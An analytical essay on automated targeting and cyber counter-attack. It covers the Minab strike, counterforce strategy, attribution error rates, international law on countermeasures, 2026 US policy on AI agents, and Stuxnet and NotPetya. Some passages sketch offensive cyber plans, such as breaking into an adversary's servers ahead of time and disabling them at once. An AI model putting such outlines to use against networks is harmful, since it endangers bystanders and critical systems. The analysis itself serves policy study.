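These accounts mostly fit together. People made the original error and failed to correct it, and Maven may have worked as its designers intended while its users relied on it for a check it did not perform. The September officials' account deserves more weight on that last point because they had direct knowledge of the investigation, although they spoke anonymously and revealed only part of what they knew. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have spotted the changes that people missed. Palantir's new tools make this more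 plausible, but they came after the strike.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when. The New Indian Express, in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, also notes that the available reporting does not show AI independently choosing the school. Human approval did not protect the school, because the people approving the target appear to have had the same wrong record as the software.

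In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* identifies the crime as launching an indiscriminate attack. The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians.

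The Pentagon had not published its own findings by 26 November 2026. Its investigation began in March, and officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been almost complete for several months. In October, sources said Pentagon leaders intended to hold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said at the time the investigation was continuing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contained provisions to force the report's release.

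### Target lists with an expiry date

Even a carefully compiled list becomes outdated if nobody maintains it. Suppose 1 per cent of the sites on a list of 1,000 stop being military each year. After seven years, roughly the time between the analyst's note and the Minab strike, about 68 entries will be wrong (1,000 × (1 − 0.99^7)). If staff recheck every site once a year, the number never rises much above 10, but even 10 errors would matter if a military struck the whole list in a day.

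Rechecking 1,000 sites at one hour each would take ten people about two and a half weeks of eight-hour days, or one person about 25 weeks. Software that compares satellite images could reduce this work, provided it sends doubtful cases to people who have time to review them.

Designers could give every target in an automated system an expiry date, so that the system would strike a site only if someone had confirmed it within, say, six months. Such a rule would have blocked the Minab strike if planners had needed to confirm the site from a recent image and had noticed the playground. It would be harder to apply to a system meant to retaliate after its headquarters had been destroyed, because nobody might be left to renew the entries. The owner would then have to accept a shrinking list or let the system use old information. An expiry date also doesn't help if a hurried analyst copies the old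 entry with a new date.

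## How the distinction was carried into cyber strategy

A list of cyber targets goes out of date even faster than a list of buildings, because a single software update can close the only way into a network. Even so, in three papers published in 2017 and 2018, strategists applied the nuclear categories of counterforce and countervalue to offensive cyber operations, which disrupt, damage or deceive an opponent's computers. They assumed that people would choose the targets, but the same categories are an obvious starting point for limiting an automated system.

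### A nuclear war plan rewritten for computers

In *A cyber SIOP*, the political scientist Austin Long adapted the American nuclear war plan to cyber strategy. He defines counterforce targets as any with significant military use, from command networks to a munitions plant, and treats banks and general industry as countervalue. His counterforce category is wider than the Pentagon handbook's list of typical nuclear targets and closer to Harvey's, which includes war industry.

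Declassified American guidance divided nuclear attacks into limited, selected, major and regional options. Long works out a cyber equivalent of each.

| Option | Nuclear version | Cyber version |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | A small strike that shows commitment and helps in a local conflict | One system of local military use, such as a radar that finds distant ships |
| Selected | A whole class of targets, such as every base for long-range bombers | Air traffic control and logistics at those bases, and the aircraft's electronics |
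| Major | Several selected options together | All the opponent's military systems, perhaps with civilian targets added |
| Regional | A strike by forces in the region | A broad class of targets in one area, such as its air defences |

A limited cyber option must be a small attack on a target whose military value is not too high. Long's example is a system for finding targets beyond the horizon, such as a long-range radar or a group of satellites. If a country's missile crews rely on one such radar to find American ships, disabling it for a day would help protect the ships and leave the country's other defences working.

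The option would not touch the sensors that warn of a nuclear attack, or the systems that leaders use to judge an attack's size. A government that loses these in a crisis may conclude that someone has blinded it before a first strike. Long recalls a 1984 Soviet exercise that simulated American bombers using heavy jamming to hit command centres, followed by a devastating attack on Soviet nuclear forces. Cyber attacks could cause even more alarm than jamming, because radar operators often know when someone is jamming them, but a good intrusion leaves no obvious sign, so an ordinary breakdown may look like an attack.

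Early-warning systems are military targets, so a rule that allowed all counterforce targets would let an automated system attack them. Long's limited option therefore needs a second rule that protects some military targets. Planners would also have to check for shared equipment. They could not safely target a radar that tracks ships if it also watches for missiles or sends its data through the same computers as the early-warning system.

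Long also suggests a selected option against an opponent's hacking units. It would target their command networks and the facilities that produce exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Some of these units are surprisingly concentrated. According to a report Long cites, a large number of Chinese cyber operations came from a single building as of 2013.

Long only outlines this option, but the main steps are fairly clear. Planners would identify the servers that send orders to hijacked computers and the machines on which the unit builds its tools. They would break into as many of these as possible beforehand, then disable them all at once so that the unit could not switch to any that still worked. A counterforce rule would put most of the hijacked computers off limits, because they belong to businesses and households that know nothing about the attack.

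### What each kind of capability is worth

*The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations* (Smeets, 2018) sorts cyber capabilities by the targets they are designed for. States build counterforce capabilities for targets that matter to a military operation, and countervalue capabilities for an opponent's vital assets, such as water supplies or public health services. Neither the flaw a capability exploits nor the type of code it delivers shows which kind it is. By contrast, a nuclear missile's accuracy gives some clue to whether its owner could use it against silos.

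Some of Smeets's examples are easier to classify than others. In 2007, Israel reportedly fed Syria's air-defence network a false picture of the sky while its aircraft bombed a nuclear reactor. This attack on the network was plainly counterforce. Smeets also counts Russia's 2008 attacks on Georgian websites as counterforce, because they accompanied an invasion and hampered Georgia's military logistics and command. But they also hit banks, schools and Western media, so much of the campaign was countervalue if judged by its targets. He classes Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, as countervalue, while Long cites it as a model for the scale of a limited option.

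Smeets thinks counterforce capabilities are most valuable when they help other forces. The Israeli aircraft had no stealth technology and relied on the cyber deception to get through. Such dependence is risky, because the air raid might have failed if the deception had failed.

Counterforce is probably also more expensive overall, even if each capability costs less. Suppose an opponent could attack by land, sea or air. A defender who wants to disrupt the attacking forces needs a different capability for each, and has to keep all three working as the opponent updates its software. The defender could instead respond to any of the three attacks with a single capability against the opponent's electricity supply. A government with a small cyber budget therefore has a reason to choose civilian targets even if it would prefer military ones.

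Smeets sets three conditions for countervalue retaliation to work well. The retaliation has to hurt enough to matter. The opponent has to recognise it as a reply and know who sent it, which is difficult in a country that is always under attack. In early 2017, for example, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported 188 high-level attacks in three months. The retaliator should also be able to control how long the effects last, so that it can offer to end them.

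The first and last conditions conflict. Smeets describes a program that copies an opponent's data before wiping it, which would let the retaliator return it after the conflict. A government that expects to get its data back may not suffer enough to change its policy. Wrecking a dam would hurt far more, but nobody could undo the damage when the opponent gave in.

### Retaliation according to effects

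Farrell and Glaser (2017), in *The Role of Effects, Saliencies and Norms in U.S. Cyberwar Doctrine*, question whether a cyber attack calls for a cyber reply. They start from the view that states care about the damage they suffer, not how an attacker caused it. A flood from a broken dam is just as bad whether the attacker used a bomb or a computer.

On this view, a government should choose the response whose effects will best deter the opponent. That will often be a conventional attack, because an opponent can see ships and aircraft but may doubt the power of a secret cyber weapon. To deter cyber attacks on civilian targets, Farrell and Glaser consider threatening punishment by cyber or conventional means. They treat cyber attacks on military targets as part of conventional warfare, which a state deters by being able to win the war as a whole.

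Conventional damage is usually easier to predict as well. Suppose a missile strike would do between $90 million and $110 million of damage, while a cyber attack has an even chance of doing nothing or doing $200 million. The average is the same, but a government trying to avoid escalation would normally choose the missile. Farrell and Glaser allow that a government might instead choose the cyber attack to show how much risk it will accept, much as in Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance.

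Farrell and Glaser then qualify their starting point with two hypothetical cases. In the first, hackers close the New York Stock Exchange for weeks, and the United States replies by bombing the business district of the attacker's capital, destroying property of equal value but hurting nobody. Farrell and Glaser expect that other countries would still see this as a serious escalation. In the second, hackers disable an important military system, and the United States bombs a similar one. They suspect that this would not seem escalatory. They acknowledge that both judgements are intuitions, but the cases suggest that an opponent may more easily accept a reply as limited if it is confined to military targets.

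An automated system would struggle to follow either version of the theory, because it would have to respond before anyone knew the extent of the damage. Martin Libicki points out in *Pulling Punches in Cyberspace* that the cost of a disruption often depends on how long the victim takes to find and repair the fault. If a closed stock exchange costs the economy $100 million per trading day, a three-week closure costs $1.5 billion. A system that responded within seconds would have to guess how long the closure would last. Farrell and Glaser also assume that the victim knows who attacked, but a fast automated system may not have identified the attacker.

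### Whether there is anything to disarm

Libicki, a RAND researcher writing in about 2010, argued that the case for disarming an opponent's nuclear forces does not apply to cyber forces. A cyber attacker needs skilled hackers, cheap hardware, a network connection, knowledge of the target and suitable tools. A cyber attack cannot destroy any of these, except perhaps the hardware. He concluded that there is "no basis for counterforce targeting in cyberwar".

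Libicki's objection is about disarming hackers and does not rule out cyber attacks on other military targets. He accepts that hackers could make an air-defence missile malfunction while aircraft destroy the site it protects. A temporary cyber effect may therefore make lasting physical damage possible.

Long does not cite Libicki, although *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies* (Lin and Zegart, 2018) later included chapters by both men. Long's option for attacking hacking units partly answers Libicki's objection. The units' command networks and tool-building facilities are real targets, and Long thinks that permanently losing their servers would significantly harm them.

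The two arguments are compatible because servers are among the cheap hardware that Libicki sets aside. A unit that loses its servers may need only a few days to replace them, and its staff still know how to break into networks. Losing its exploits would set the unit back more if it had no copies. But a defender can make an exploit useless without attacking anyone, by repairing the flaw it depends on. Libicki observes that victims usually repair a flaw once an attack has exposed it, so using an exploit tends to make it useless.

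Long's option therefore amounts to disruption, and its value depends on timing. Suppose an attack stops a hacking unit for 3 days, and the defender then needs 27 days to find another way in. Under repeated attacks, the unit would lose 10 per cent of its working time. If it kept spare servers and tightened its security, it might lose only one day in 60, or less than 2 per cent. That would hardly affect a campaign of theft and sabotage lasting several years. However, stopping the unit for even a day could be decisive if its only task was to disable air defences on the first morning of an invasion.

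Deterrence by denial is weak against hackers who can wait and try again, so a defender who wants to deter them has to rely more on its own security or on punishment. Libicki argues that retaliation in cyberspace can rarely disarm the other side for long, so its only justification is to change the opponent's behaviour. He concludes that the retaliator therefore cannot excuse harm to civilians as an unavoidable side effect of a military gain.

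This makes a counterforce limit more important, because it protects the civilians whose suffering would be hardest to justify, but also less attractive, because it leaves the retaliator with targets whose loss the opponent may easily bear. Long's other suggestions might hurt the opponent more. For example, wiping the servers that run censorship could badly hurt a government that values it, and need not kill anyone. But it is doubtful that those servers are a counterforce target, since their main use is to control a population.

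Temporary effects help stability in one way. If neither side can disarm the other's hackers by cyber attack, neither gains much by attacking them first, unlike states that face each other with vulnerable missile silos. Bombing could still make a first strike tempting. Long notes that the US Air Force planned in 2014 to put all 39 of its cyber teams, including 19 that might carry out attacks, at five bases. A handful of nuclear strikes, and possibly a strong conventional attack, could have put the whole force out of action. Bombing would disarm these units more easily than a cyber attack would, though hackers who survived could start again elsewhere.

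Libicki's argument also weakens the case for retaliating at machine speed. A delay gives the attacker time to strengthen its defences, but he doubts this would help much, and staying on high alert is expensive for the attacker. He suggests that a government could pursue the hackers through the courts while it works out who was responsible. An automated system may still need to act quickly to stop an attack in progress, which is a different purpose from punishing one.

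### Why civilian networks are easier to reach

A military can aim a nuclear missile at almost any fixed target whose position it knows, but an exploit may work on only one type of system, and an attacker usually has to get inside the target network before a crisis begins. Long describes an air-defence system linked by its own fibre-optic cables and encrypted radio. To reach it, an attacker might have to smuggle in altered hardware or transmit code from an aircraft, and would also need a sample of the system's software to practise on.

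Banks and other businesses are often easier to reach than military targets, because they use widely sold software and stay connected to public networks. Long thinks attackers could gain access to some of them in days rather than months. Tools that find software flaws faster than human teams did in 2017 could also shorten the work of getting into military targets, but they would not by themselves provide a connection to a closed network.

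A government that has prepared nothing before an attack will find mostly civilian targets within reach. A small nuclear force that survives a first strike is also pushed toward civilian targets. To limit an automated cyber system's retaliation to military targets, its owner has to break into the opponent's military networks in peacetime and stay there undetected. Long warns that an opponent who discovers such an intrusion, especially in its nuclear command network, may find it extremely provocative.

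### Russia's attacks on Ukraine

Russia's record in Ukraine fits this account. *Russia's Countervalue Cyber Approach* (Wilde, 2024) finds that Russian cyber attacks over the previous decade overwhelmingly targeted civilian infrastructure. Early in the full-scale invasion of 2022, Russia disrupted the Viasat satellite network, probably to hamper Ukrainian military communications. Wilde treats this as an attempt at counterforce. A Ukrainian government agency reported that the attackers turned from military targets towards public services and energy companies as the war went on.

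Wilde thinks Russia targeted civilian systems partly by choice and partly from necessity. Russian officers had long written that information warfare should break an opponent's morale as well as its military networks. Military systems were also harder to penetrate than civilian ones.

Wilde judges that the attacks achieved no visible military or political aim and backfired by strengthening Ukrainian resolve and bringing in more Western help. In late 2023, hackers from Russian military intelligence shut down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. In doing so, they gave up long-standing access to its network that they could have kept using for spying, and the company restored service within days.

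After studying more than thirty air campaigns, the political scientist Robert Pape concluded that inflicting more harm on civilians hardly ever coerces a government. Wilde also cites surveys in the United States, Britain and Israel in which cyber attacks on civilian targets made people more angry than anxious and did not reduce their trust in the state's protection. Libicki had warned of this reaction, because anger makes an opponent more likely to hit back, whereas fear may make it back down.

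There is strong evidence that Russia's cyber attacks failed to break Ukrainian morale, but it is less clear that the choice of targets explains the failure. Missiles and artillery were doing far worse damage at the same time, so a power cut or a dead phone network may have added little to the public's fear. The Viasat attack also seems to have achieved little. Wilde cites a report in which an official denied that it had a huge effect on Ukrainian military communications. Successful operations against military networks may also remain secret, and Wilde accepts that only the commanders on each side probably know the full extent of the cyber war. Ukraine is therefore good evidence against expecting much from countervalue cyber attacks, but it provides little evidence of how well a counterforce campaign would have worked.

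### The 2015 norm on critical infrastructure

States had already discussed a limit on civilian targets. In 2015 a United Nations group of governmental experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China (Savage, *2015 GGE Norms*), recommended 11 norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, the General Assembly welcomed the group's report without a vote and called on states to be guided by it.

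One norm covers critical infrastructure, but almost every part of its wording limits its scope. Under it, a state should not conduct or knowingly support a cyber operation that breaches the state's obligations under international law and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs" its use in serving the public.

The norm is voluntary, and it applies only to activity that already breaches international law. The United Nations report states that such norms do not seek to prohibit action that is otherwise lawful. If an army may lawfully disable a power station during a war, the norm does not prohibit the army from doing so. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* points out that the UN Charter already bans the threat or use of force, which partly overlaps with the norm.

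The word "intentionally" matters for automated systems. If a program disables an attacker's server and then accidentally spreads to a hospital, its owner could say that nobody intended the damage. The wording leaves unclear whether an unintended interruption of the hospital's services would count as "otherwise" impairing them.

The norm also does not define critical infrastructure. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the American government's list includes film studios, so North Korea's hack of Sony probably qualified as an attack on critical infrastructure. For many targets, a counterforce limit would differ from the norm on whether an attack is allowed.

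| Target | Under a counterforce limit | Under the 2015 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Closed air-defence network | Allowed | Probably not protected, because it does not serve the public directly |
| Nuclear early-warning system | Allowed unless a separate rule excludes it | Probably not protected, for the same reason |
| Hospital network in peacetime | Forbidden | Protected against unlawful, intentional damage |
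| Toy factory | Forbidden | Protected only if the state counts it as critical |

The expert group finished its work in June 2015, but its agreed text did not keep civilian infrastructure safe for long. Smeets recounts that hackers shut down almost 60 electrical substations in Ukraine that December, leaving more than 230,000 people without power for several hours. Russia had taken part in the expert group, and Wilde includes such attacks in Russia's long campaign.

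Farrell and Glaser explored a stricter norm, under which states would not attack critical infrastructure even on a small scale. They worried that a limited attack could spread further than intended, and that after the first attack there might be no natural stopping point. They admitted that states often break rules protecting civilians, but observed that in long wars governments have often broken them only late and in desperation. A norm could therefore delay such attacks even if it did not prevent them.

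They thought a formal agreement between the major powers was more promising than a norm for nuclear command systems. Such an agreement would protect some of the military targets that a counterforce limit leaves exposed. It would almost certainly have to ban spying on those systems as well, because an intruder collecting intelligence looks much the same as one preparing an attack.

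## Automated counter-attack in cyberspace

The strategists of 2017 and 2018 left the choice of cyber targets to planners who had months to prepare. An automated counter-attack system has to choose a target in seconds, and the target is often a computer that the defender has never examined.

If software at a power company detects that someone is sending destructive commands to the control room, it can cut the connection, which affects only the company's own network. If it also disables the computer at the other end, it has carried out a cyber counter-attack in four stages: it detected an attack, attributed it, acted on authority its owner gave it beforehand, and affected someone else's machine.

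A counterforce limit fits poorly here because many attackers are criminals or spies with no military forces to hit. The nearest equivalent is a rule that the software may damage only computers the attacker owns or rents, not ones the attacker has hijacked. An error at any of the four stages can break that rule.

Programs with the technical capabilities for automated counter-attack have existed for a decade. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which programs defended themselves and attacked each other without human help. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja, 2024) describes how the winner, Mayhem, repaired flaws in its own software and exploited flaws in its rivals'. But every other program in the contest was an opponent, and the damage was confined to the contest. On the internet, Mayhem would have had to identify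 its opponents and determine what else ran on their machines.

### What Snowden said about MonsterMind

MonsterMind is the best-known plan for automated counter-attack, though it may never have existed. Edward Snowden, a former contractor who had leaked secret documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), described the program to the journalist James Bamford of *Wired* in August 2014. According to *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously* (Zetter, 2014), algorithms would search records of internet traffic for signs of a foreign attack and block it at once. The program might one day also counter-attack without human involvement.

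Snowden worried that automated counter-attacks could hit the wrong target. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, he said, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* reports that the NSA declined to comment on specifics.

Much of the story therefore rests on Snowden's account. SecurityWeek's *NSA Has New Cyberwarfare Tool, Snowden Documents Show* attributes the disclosure to a leaked document, but the other two reports rely on the interview. Snowden said the program was still in development when he left his job in 2013. Zetter wrote that it was unclear whether MonsterMind existed, or whether it was the same as Plan X, a $110 million DARPA research program that included work on very fast, pre-programmed attacks.

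Snowden also did not say what the counterstrike would do. It might have disabled the attacking computer, or only removed the attacker's tools from it. If the computer belonged to a hospital, disabling it could endanger patients, while removing the tools might leave the hospital better off, although the NSA would have broken into the hospital's computer in either case.

### Detecting an attack

Software often detects attacks by looking for patterns in traffic. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, told Zetter that a record of one connection reveals little. Hundreds or thousands of connections from one place to one machine might indicate an attack. A defender who knows an opponent's tools can also look for the traces those tools leave.

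Such patterns can also have innocent causes. If a popular news story links to a small charity's website, the rush of readers may look like an attempt to overwhelm it. If the software blocks them by mistake, the charity loses an afternoon's visitors, but if it counter-attacks, it damages the readers' computers.

The software also has to identify the kind of intrusion. States generally regard spying that has little or no effect on a network as lawful, according to Haataja, so such spying gives the victim much weaker grounds for counter-attacking than sabotage does. But spying and preparing for sabotage look much the same, so a system allowed to respond only to sabotage has to wait for the damage to begin or guess what the intruder intends.

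Watching for attacks on a whole country also raises privacy concerns. Snowden argued that to identify hostile traffic, MonsterMind would have to intercept all traffic entering from abroad, including private messages, without a warrant. A company that monitors only its own network mostly avoids this objection, but it has much less information about where an attack began.

### The machine, its operator and the state

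Attribution can answer several different questions, and a correct answer to one of them may be no help with the others.

| What the defender identifies | Typical evidence | What may still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | Network addresses and traffic records | Who controls it, who owns it and who depends on it |
| The operator | Tools, working habits, records from other intrusions | Whether the operator works for a government |
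| The state | Intelligence from human sources and intercepted messages | Whether the state owns the machine that sent the attack |

Suppose an intelligence officer from country B breaks into a hospital's computer in country C and uses it to attack a power company in country A. The company's software correctly traces the attack to that computer, and investigators later correctly identify the officer and his government. A counter-attack on the computer would still have disabled a hospital in a country that had done nothing wrong.

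Blaze said that attackers launder their traffic through innocent people's computers in "pretty much all attacks", and that anyone building a system like MonsterMind would know this. He still considered hacking back a problem. To target only the attacker's own systems, the software would have to establish who owns each machine as well as who is using it, which traffic records seldom show.

Identifying the state is harder still. Stroppa, in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, notes that some of the evidence may exist only outside cyberspace, and that a government has to weigh how reliable, direct and specific each piece is. She considers autonomous systems incapable of this weighing because nobody can encode human judgement in a program. That claim is too strong now that AI models can read and compare intelligence reports.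 Her point about evidence outside cyberspace is stronger, because even a very capable model cannot weigh an informant's report that has not yet arrived.

Even a low error rate produces many mistakes if the system responds often. If it responds automatically 200 times a year and identifies the attacker correctly in 95 per cent of those cases, it hits the wrong party ten times.

| Correct attributions | Wrong parties hit, at 200 responses a year |
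|---|---|
| 95% | 10 a year |
| 99% | 2 a year |
| 99.9% | 1 every five years |

These figures also depend on what "correct" means. Suppose the 95 per cent refers to tracing the right machine, and six in ten of those machines are hijacked. In 200 responses, the system traces the right machine 190 times, but 114 of those machines belong to bystanders. Only 76 responses damage the attacker's own systems.

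An owner could instead let the software counter-attack only when the evidence is very strong. If 40 of the 200 attacks a year met a standard of 99.5 per cent certainty, the system would hit the wrong party about once in five years. It would still block the other 160 attacks and leave people to investigate them.

Proving that the system meets that standard would take about 15 years at 40 cases a year. To be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below half a per cent, testers would need about 600 cases without a mistake, and they would have to know who was really responsible in each. Attackers would change their methods in the meantime, and some might plant false evidence to provoke a response.

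### The law of countermeasures

An owner can authorise software in advance, but only to take actions within the owner's legal powers. A state may use force in self-defence after an armed attack, which means only the gravest uses of force. Stroppa found no state or international organisation that had publicly classed a cyber operation as an armed attack. For most intrusions, a state that wants to hit back has to rely on countermeasures.

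A countermeasure is an act that would normally break a state's obligations to another state, but that the law excuses because the other state broke the law first. For example, a state might disable a foreign government's server to make that government stop an unlawful attack. The UN's International Law Commission has set out conditions for countermeasures, four of which matter most for automation.

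A state may take countermeasures only if the original act breached international law and another state is responsible for it. On the usual view, this rules out countermeasures against a criminal gang that no state directs. The injured state acts at its own risk, so if its software targets the wrong state, the counter-attack itself breaches international law.

The proportionality test for countermeasures compares the countermeasure with the injury that prompted it, taking into account the importance of the rights at stake. This differs from the proportionality test in the law of war. A countermeasure can be disproportionate even if nothing milder would make the other state stop.

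Courts do not require a response to match the original wrong exactly. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, relies on a 1978 arbitration about air travel. France had stopped an American airline from switching to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris. The United States threatened to halt all of Air France's flights from Paris to Los Angeles, a much bigger step. The arbitrators ruled that this was not "clearly disproportionate", because proportionality can only be judged approximately.

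That tolerance has limits. When Hungary abandoned a joint dam project, Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the Danube. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

**Reversibility.** Countermeasures are meant to make a state comply with its legal obligations, not to punish it, so they should be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. Flooding a server with traffic usually fits better than wiping it, because the service returns when the flood stops. But a flood that lasts for months is hard to call temporary. Margulies adds that blocking a financial network even briefly can make investors lose trades that they can never recover.

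Before taking countermeasures, the injured state must call on the other state to stop. It must also announce the countermeasures and offer to negotiate. In urgent cases it may skip the announcement, but Stroppa argues that it must still call on the other state to stop. Some scholars doubt that the law requires such a call.

Designers can prepare for part of each condition, but some of the work remains until an attack happens.

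| Condition | What designers can settle in advance | What someone must judge at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible state | A list of servers and tools linked to known units | Whether this attack is unlawful, and whose it is |
| Proportionality | A cap on the size and length of the response | How much harm the attack has done |
| Reversibility | Methods that delete nothing and can stop on command | Whether a short outage will cause lasting harm |
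| Notice | A message that the software sends automatically | Whether the case is too urgent to wait for a reply |

As the notice row shows, an automatic procedure may achieve very little. For example, software can send a foreign ministry a demand to stop and then counter-attack two seconds later, which gives nobody a chance to comply.

None of these conditions requires a counterforce limit. Margulies notes that a state may direct a countermeasure at civilian networks to pressure the government responsible, subject to proportionality. A state that wants its software to spare civilian networks would have to add that limit itself. The law is stricter about geography, because a countermeasure against country B does not excuse damage to a hospital in country C.

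### Whether software can meet the conditions

Haataja examines automated counter-attack using a hypothetical system called Chaos, which protects the government and critical infrastructure of state A. State B attacks, and blocking does not stop the attack. If Chaos only traces the source and collects intelligence, few states would object. If it disrupts computers in state B, it probably violates that state's sovereignty, and if it causes serious physical damage, its response is probably a use of force. State A is responsible in both cases, even if it did not intend the damage.

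If state A claimed self-defence, Chaos would have to establish that state B was responsible, that the attack was grave enough, that blocking and diplomacy would not work, and that its reply was proportionate. Haataja accepts that a system able to do all this could act lawfully. Programmers could write some of the tests in advance, but whether an incident counts as an armed attack is partly a political decision that depends on relations between the two states and on what else is happening.

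Speed makes an error more dangerous. If state B has a similar system, that system may identify Chaos's response as a new attack and reply to it. At two seconds per reply, the two systems would exchange 30 attacks in a minute, before the two governments had contacted each other.

Margulies is more favourable to automation. He worries that strict rules reward whoever strikes first, because an attack on a power grid may be over before investigators can study it. He would therefore give the victim a "margin of appreciation", meaning some leeway if its response turns out larger than it should have been. In return, the victim would have to take every feasible precaution. It should study an opponent's networks in advance, use other systems to monitor the one that acts, help repair any damage to bystanders, and regularly review the software's performance.

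These precautions would help most with proportionality, because a state that has mapped an opponent's network is less likely to cause an unexpected outage. They would help less with attribution, because leeway about the size of a response does not prevent it from hitting the wrong state. Studying the opponent's networks from the inside also risks the provocation that Long described.

Margulies also gives an example in which there is little need for speed. A state finds that foreign agents have sent infected emails to staff at a power plant. It has time to search the plant's network and warn the staff, so an immediate use of force would be neither necessary nor proportionate. An owner could therefore reserve automatic counter-attack for attacks already causing serious damage, and let people decide how to respond to the rest.

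Another legal route, the plea of necessity, does not require attribution. It allows a state to break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, whoever caused it. *Cyber Operations and Automatic Hack Backs Under International Law on Necessity* (2024), also by Haataja, argues that this could justify an automatic hack-back, but only if the system can make complex judgements about the danger and the alternatives. A state also cannot rely on the plea if the response would seriously impair another state's essential interests, which could include the hospital in country C. Stroppa cites France's position that a government must decide each case politically, which would rule out a standing automatic response.

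She finds more room for automation in retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts. Software could warn the intruder, slow the attack, or lead the intruder to decoy files on the defender's own network. Retorsion does not require a state to be responsible for the intrusion, and no special test of proportionality applies. Such measures cover much useful defence, and hardly any of them require damaging someone else's computer.

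### American policy in 2026

The US government now wants to use AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for this work. The White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America*, published in March 2026, promises to adopt them in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption". It also promises incentives for private companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. The strategy sets no limit on what an agent may hit and does not specify whether a person must approve each attack.

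The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 12 August, is much more specific but covers a narrower activity. It creates a program in which vetted American companies, under government control, carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. These operations may include the "manipulation, disruption, denial, degradation, or destruction" of computer systems and the data on them.

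The memorandum limits both targets and effects. Procedures must "ensure operational activity targets only CE-TCOs", its abbreviation for foreign criminal organisations that commit cyber crime against Americans or American interests. The two directors who run the program may not approve an operation likely to "result in the loss of life or serious injury" or "rise to the level of use of force or armed attack under international law".

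The directors must review every operation and approve it in writing before a company acts, so the program does not create an automated response system. The memorandum encourages automation to streamline the program, but only within its other requirements. How much control the directors have through each approval will depend on how broad the operation is. Software has little to decide when the target is one named server, but if the directors approve disabling a gang's whole network, an AI agent could be left to decide which machines belong to that network.

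The target limit also applies to a group rather than to the machines it owns. Criminal groups also use hijacked computers, and the memorandum does not state whether these count as part of the target. A company that discovers it has exceeded its approval "shall cease such operation" and report the mistake. The memorandum's examples are all American: a US person, a system in the United States, or a system that a US person controls. The duty would also apply if a company accidentally disabled a clinic in Brazil that was outside the approved operation, but only once the company noticed the mistake.

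Under another provision, the government will assume that a group is not part of a foreign government, or wholly under its direction, "unless clear intelligence exists establishing such connection". This makes attribution easier, and the assumption will often be right. But when the intelligence is only suggestive, the program may treat a state's hackers as criminals, and that state may see the response as a US attack on its agents. The assumption also doesn't solve the problem with countermeasures, because they require a responsible state.

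The limit on effects depends heavily on the word "likely". An operation with a one-in-five chance of killing someone might not count as likely to do so, although few people would consider it safe. The memorandum partly addresses this by requiring companies to report immediately if they come to believe that an approved operation "may result in" such an outcome.

Detailed operating procedures were due within 60 days, by 11 October, and parts of them must follow a classified annex. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS soon after the memorandum, warned that the memorandum lacked details that would determine whether the effort succeeded. One such detail is how to treat hijacked machines abroad.

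### Whether code stays on its target

Unlike a bullet, which stops when it hits something, a program can copy itself and keep spreading. Two well-known cases show that whether it does damage along the way depends on its code.

Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reportedly came from the United States and Israel. The computers that ran the centrifuges at Natanz were not connected to the internet, so Stuxnet's developers had to program all its instructions in advance. It spread by itself to computers in other countries, which its developers probably did not want, but it was built to act only on a specific equipment configuration known to be in use at Natanz. According to Haataja, it damaged about 1,000 centrifuges there and could not deliver its destructive payload outside Iran.

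NotPetya had no comparable restriction. In June 2017 attackers hid it in an update to accounting software popular with Ukrainian businesses. It then spread automatically through company networks and made computers unusable. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying gave victims no workable way to recover their files. The damage reached the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck, a hospital group in Pennsylvania and even the Russian oil company Rosneft. A White House estimate put the total cost at about $10 billion. In February 2018 the American and British governments blamed the Russian military.

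The attackers targeted NotPetya loosely, by choosing software that mostly Ukrainian firms used. But many of those firms had links to networks abroad, and the code did not check where it was before doing damage. Stuxnet's developers lost control of where their code spread, but they controlled what would trigger the damage. In an automated system, the check before the damage is a target profile, and it has to be more accurate the further the code spreads. If a program reaches 100,000 computers and wrongly identifies one in 10,000 as its target, it damages ten computers belonging to bystanders.

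Stuxnet's check worked because its developers knew the target in detail and could test the code beforehand. An automated system that responds to an unknown machine within seconds has neither advantage. Haataja also imagines a version of Stuxnet that is given only a goal and learns how to reach it. Its developers would be less able to predict its path, and their tests could only sample the behaviour that determined how closely it kept to any limit. The state that released it would remain responsible for damage it caused in other countries.

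France and Iran have taken positions that suggest any unauthorised entry into their networks violates their sovereignty, whereas New Zealand does not think that every intrusion does. A country that releases a self-spreading program could therefore break the law, in some countries' view, even if the copies that enter their networks do no damage.

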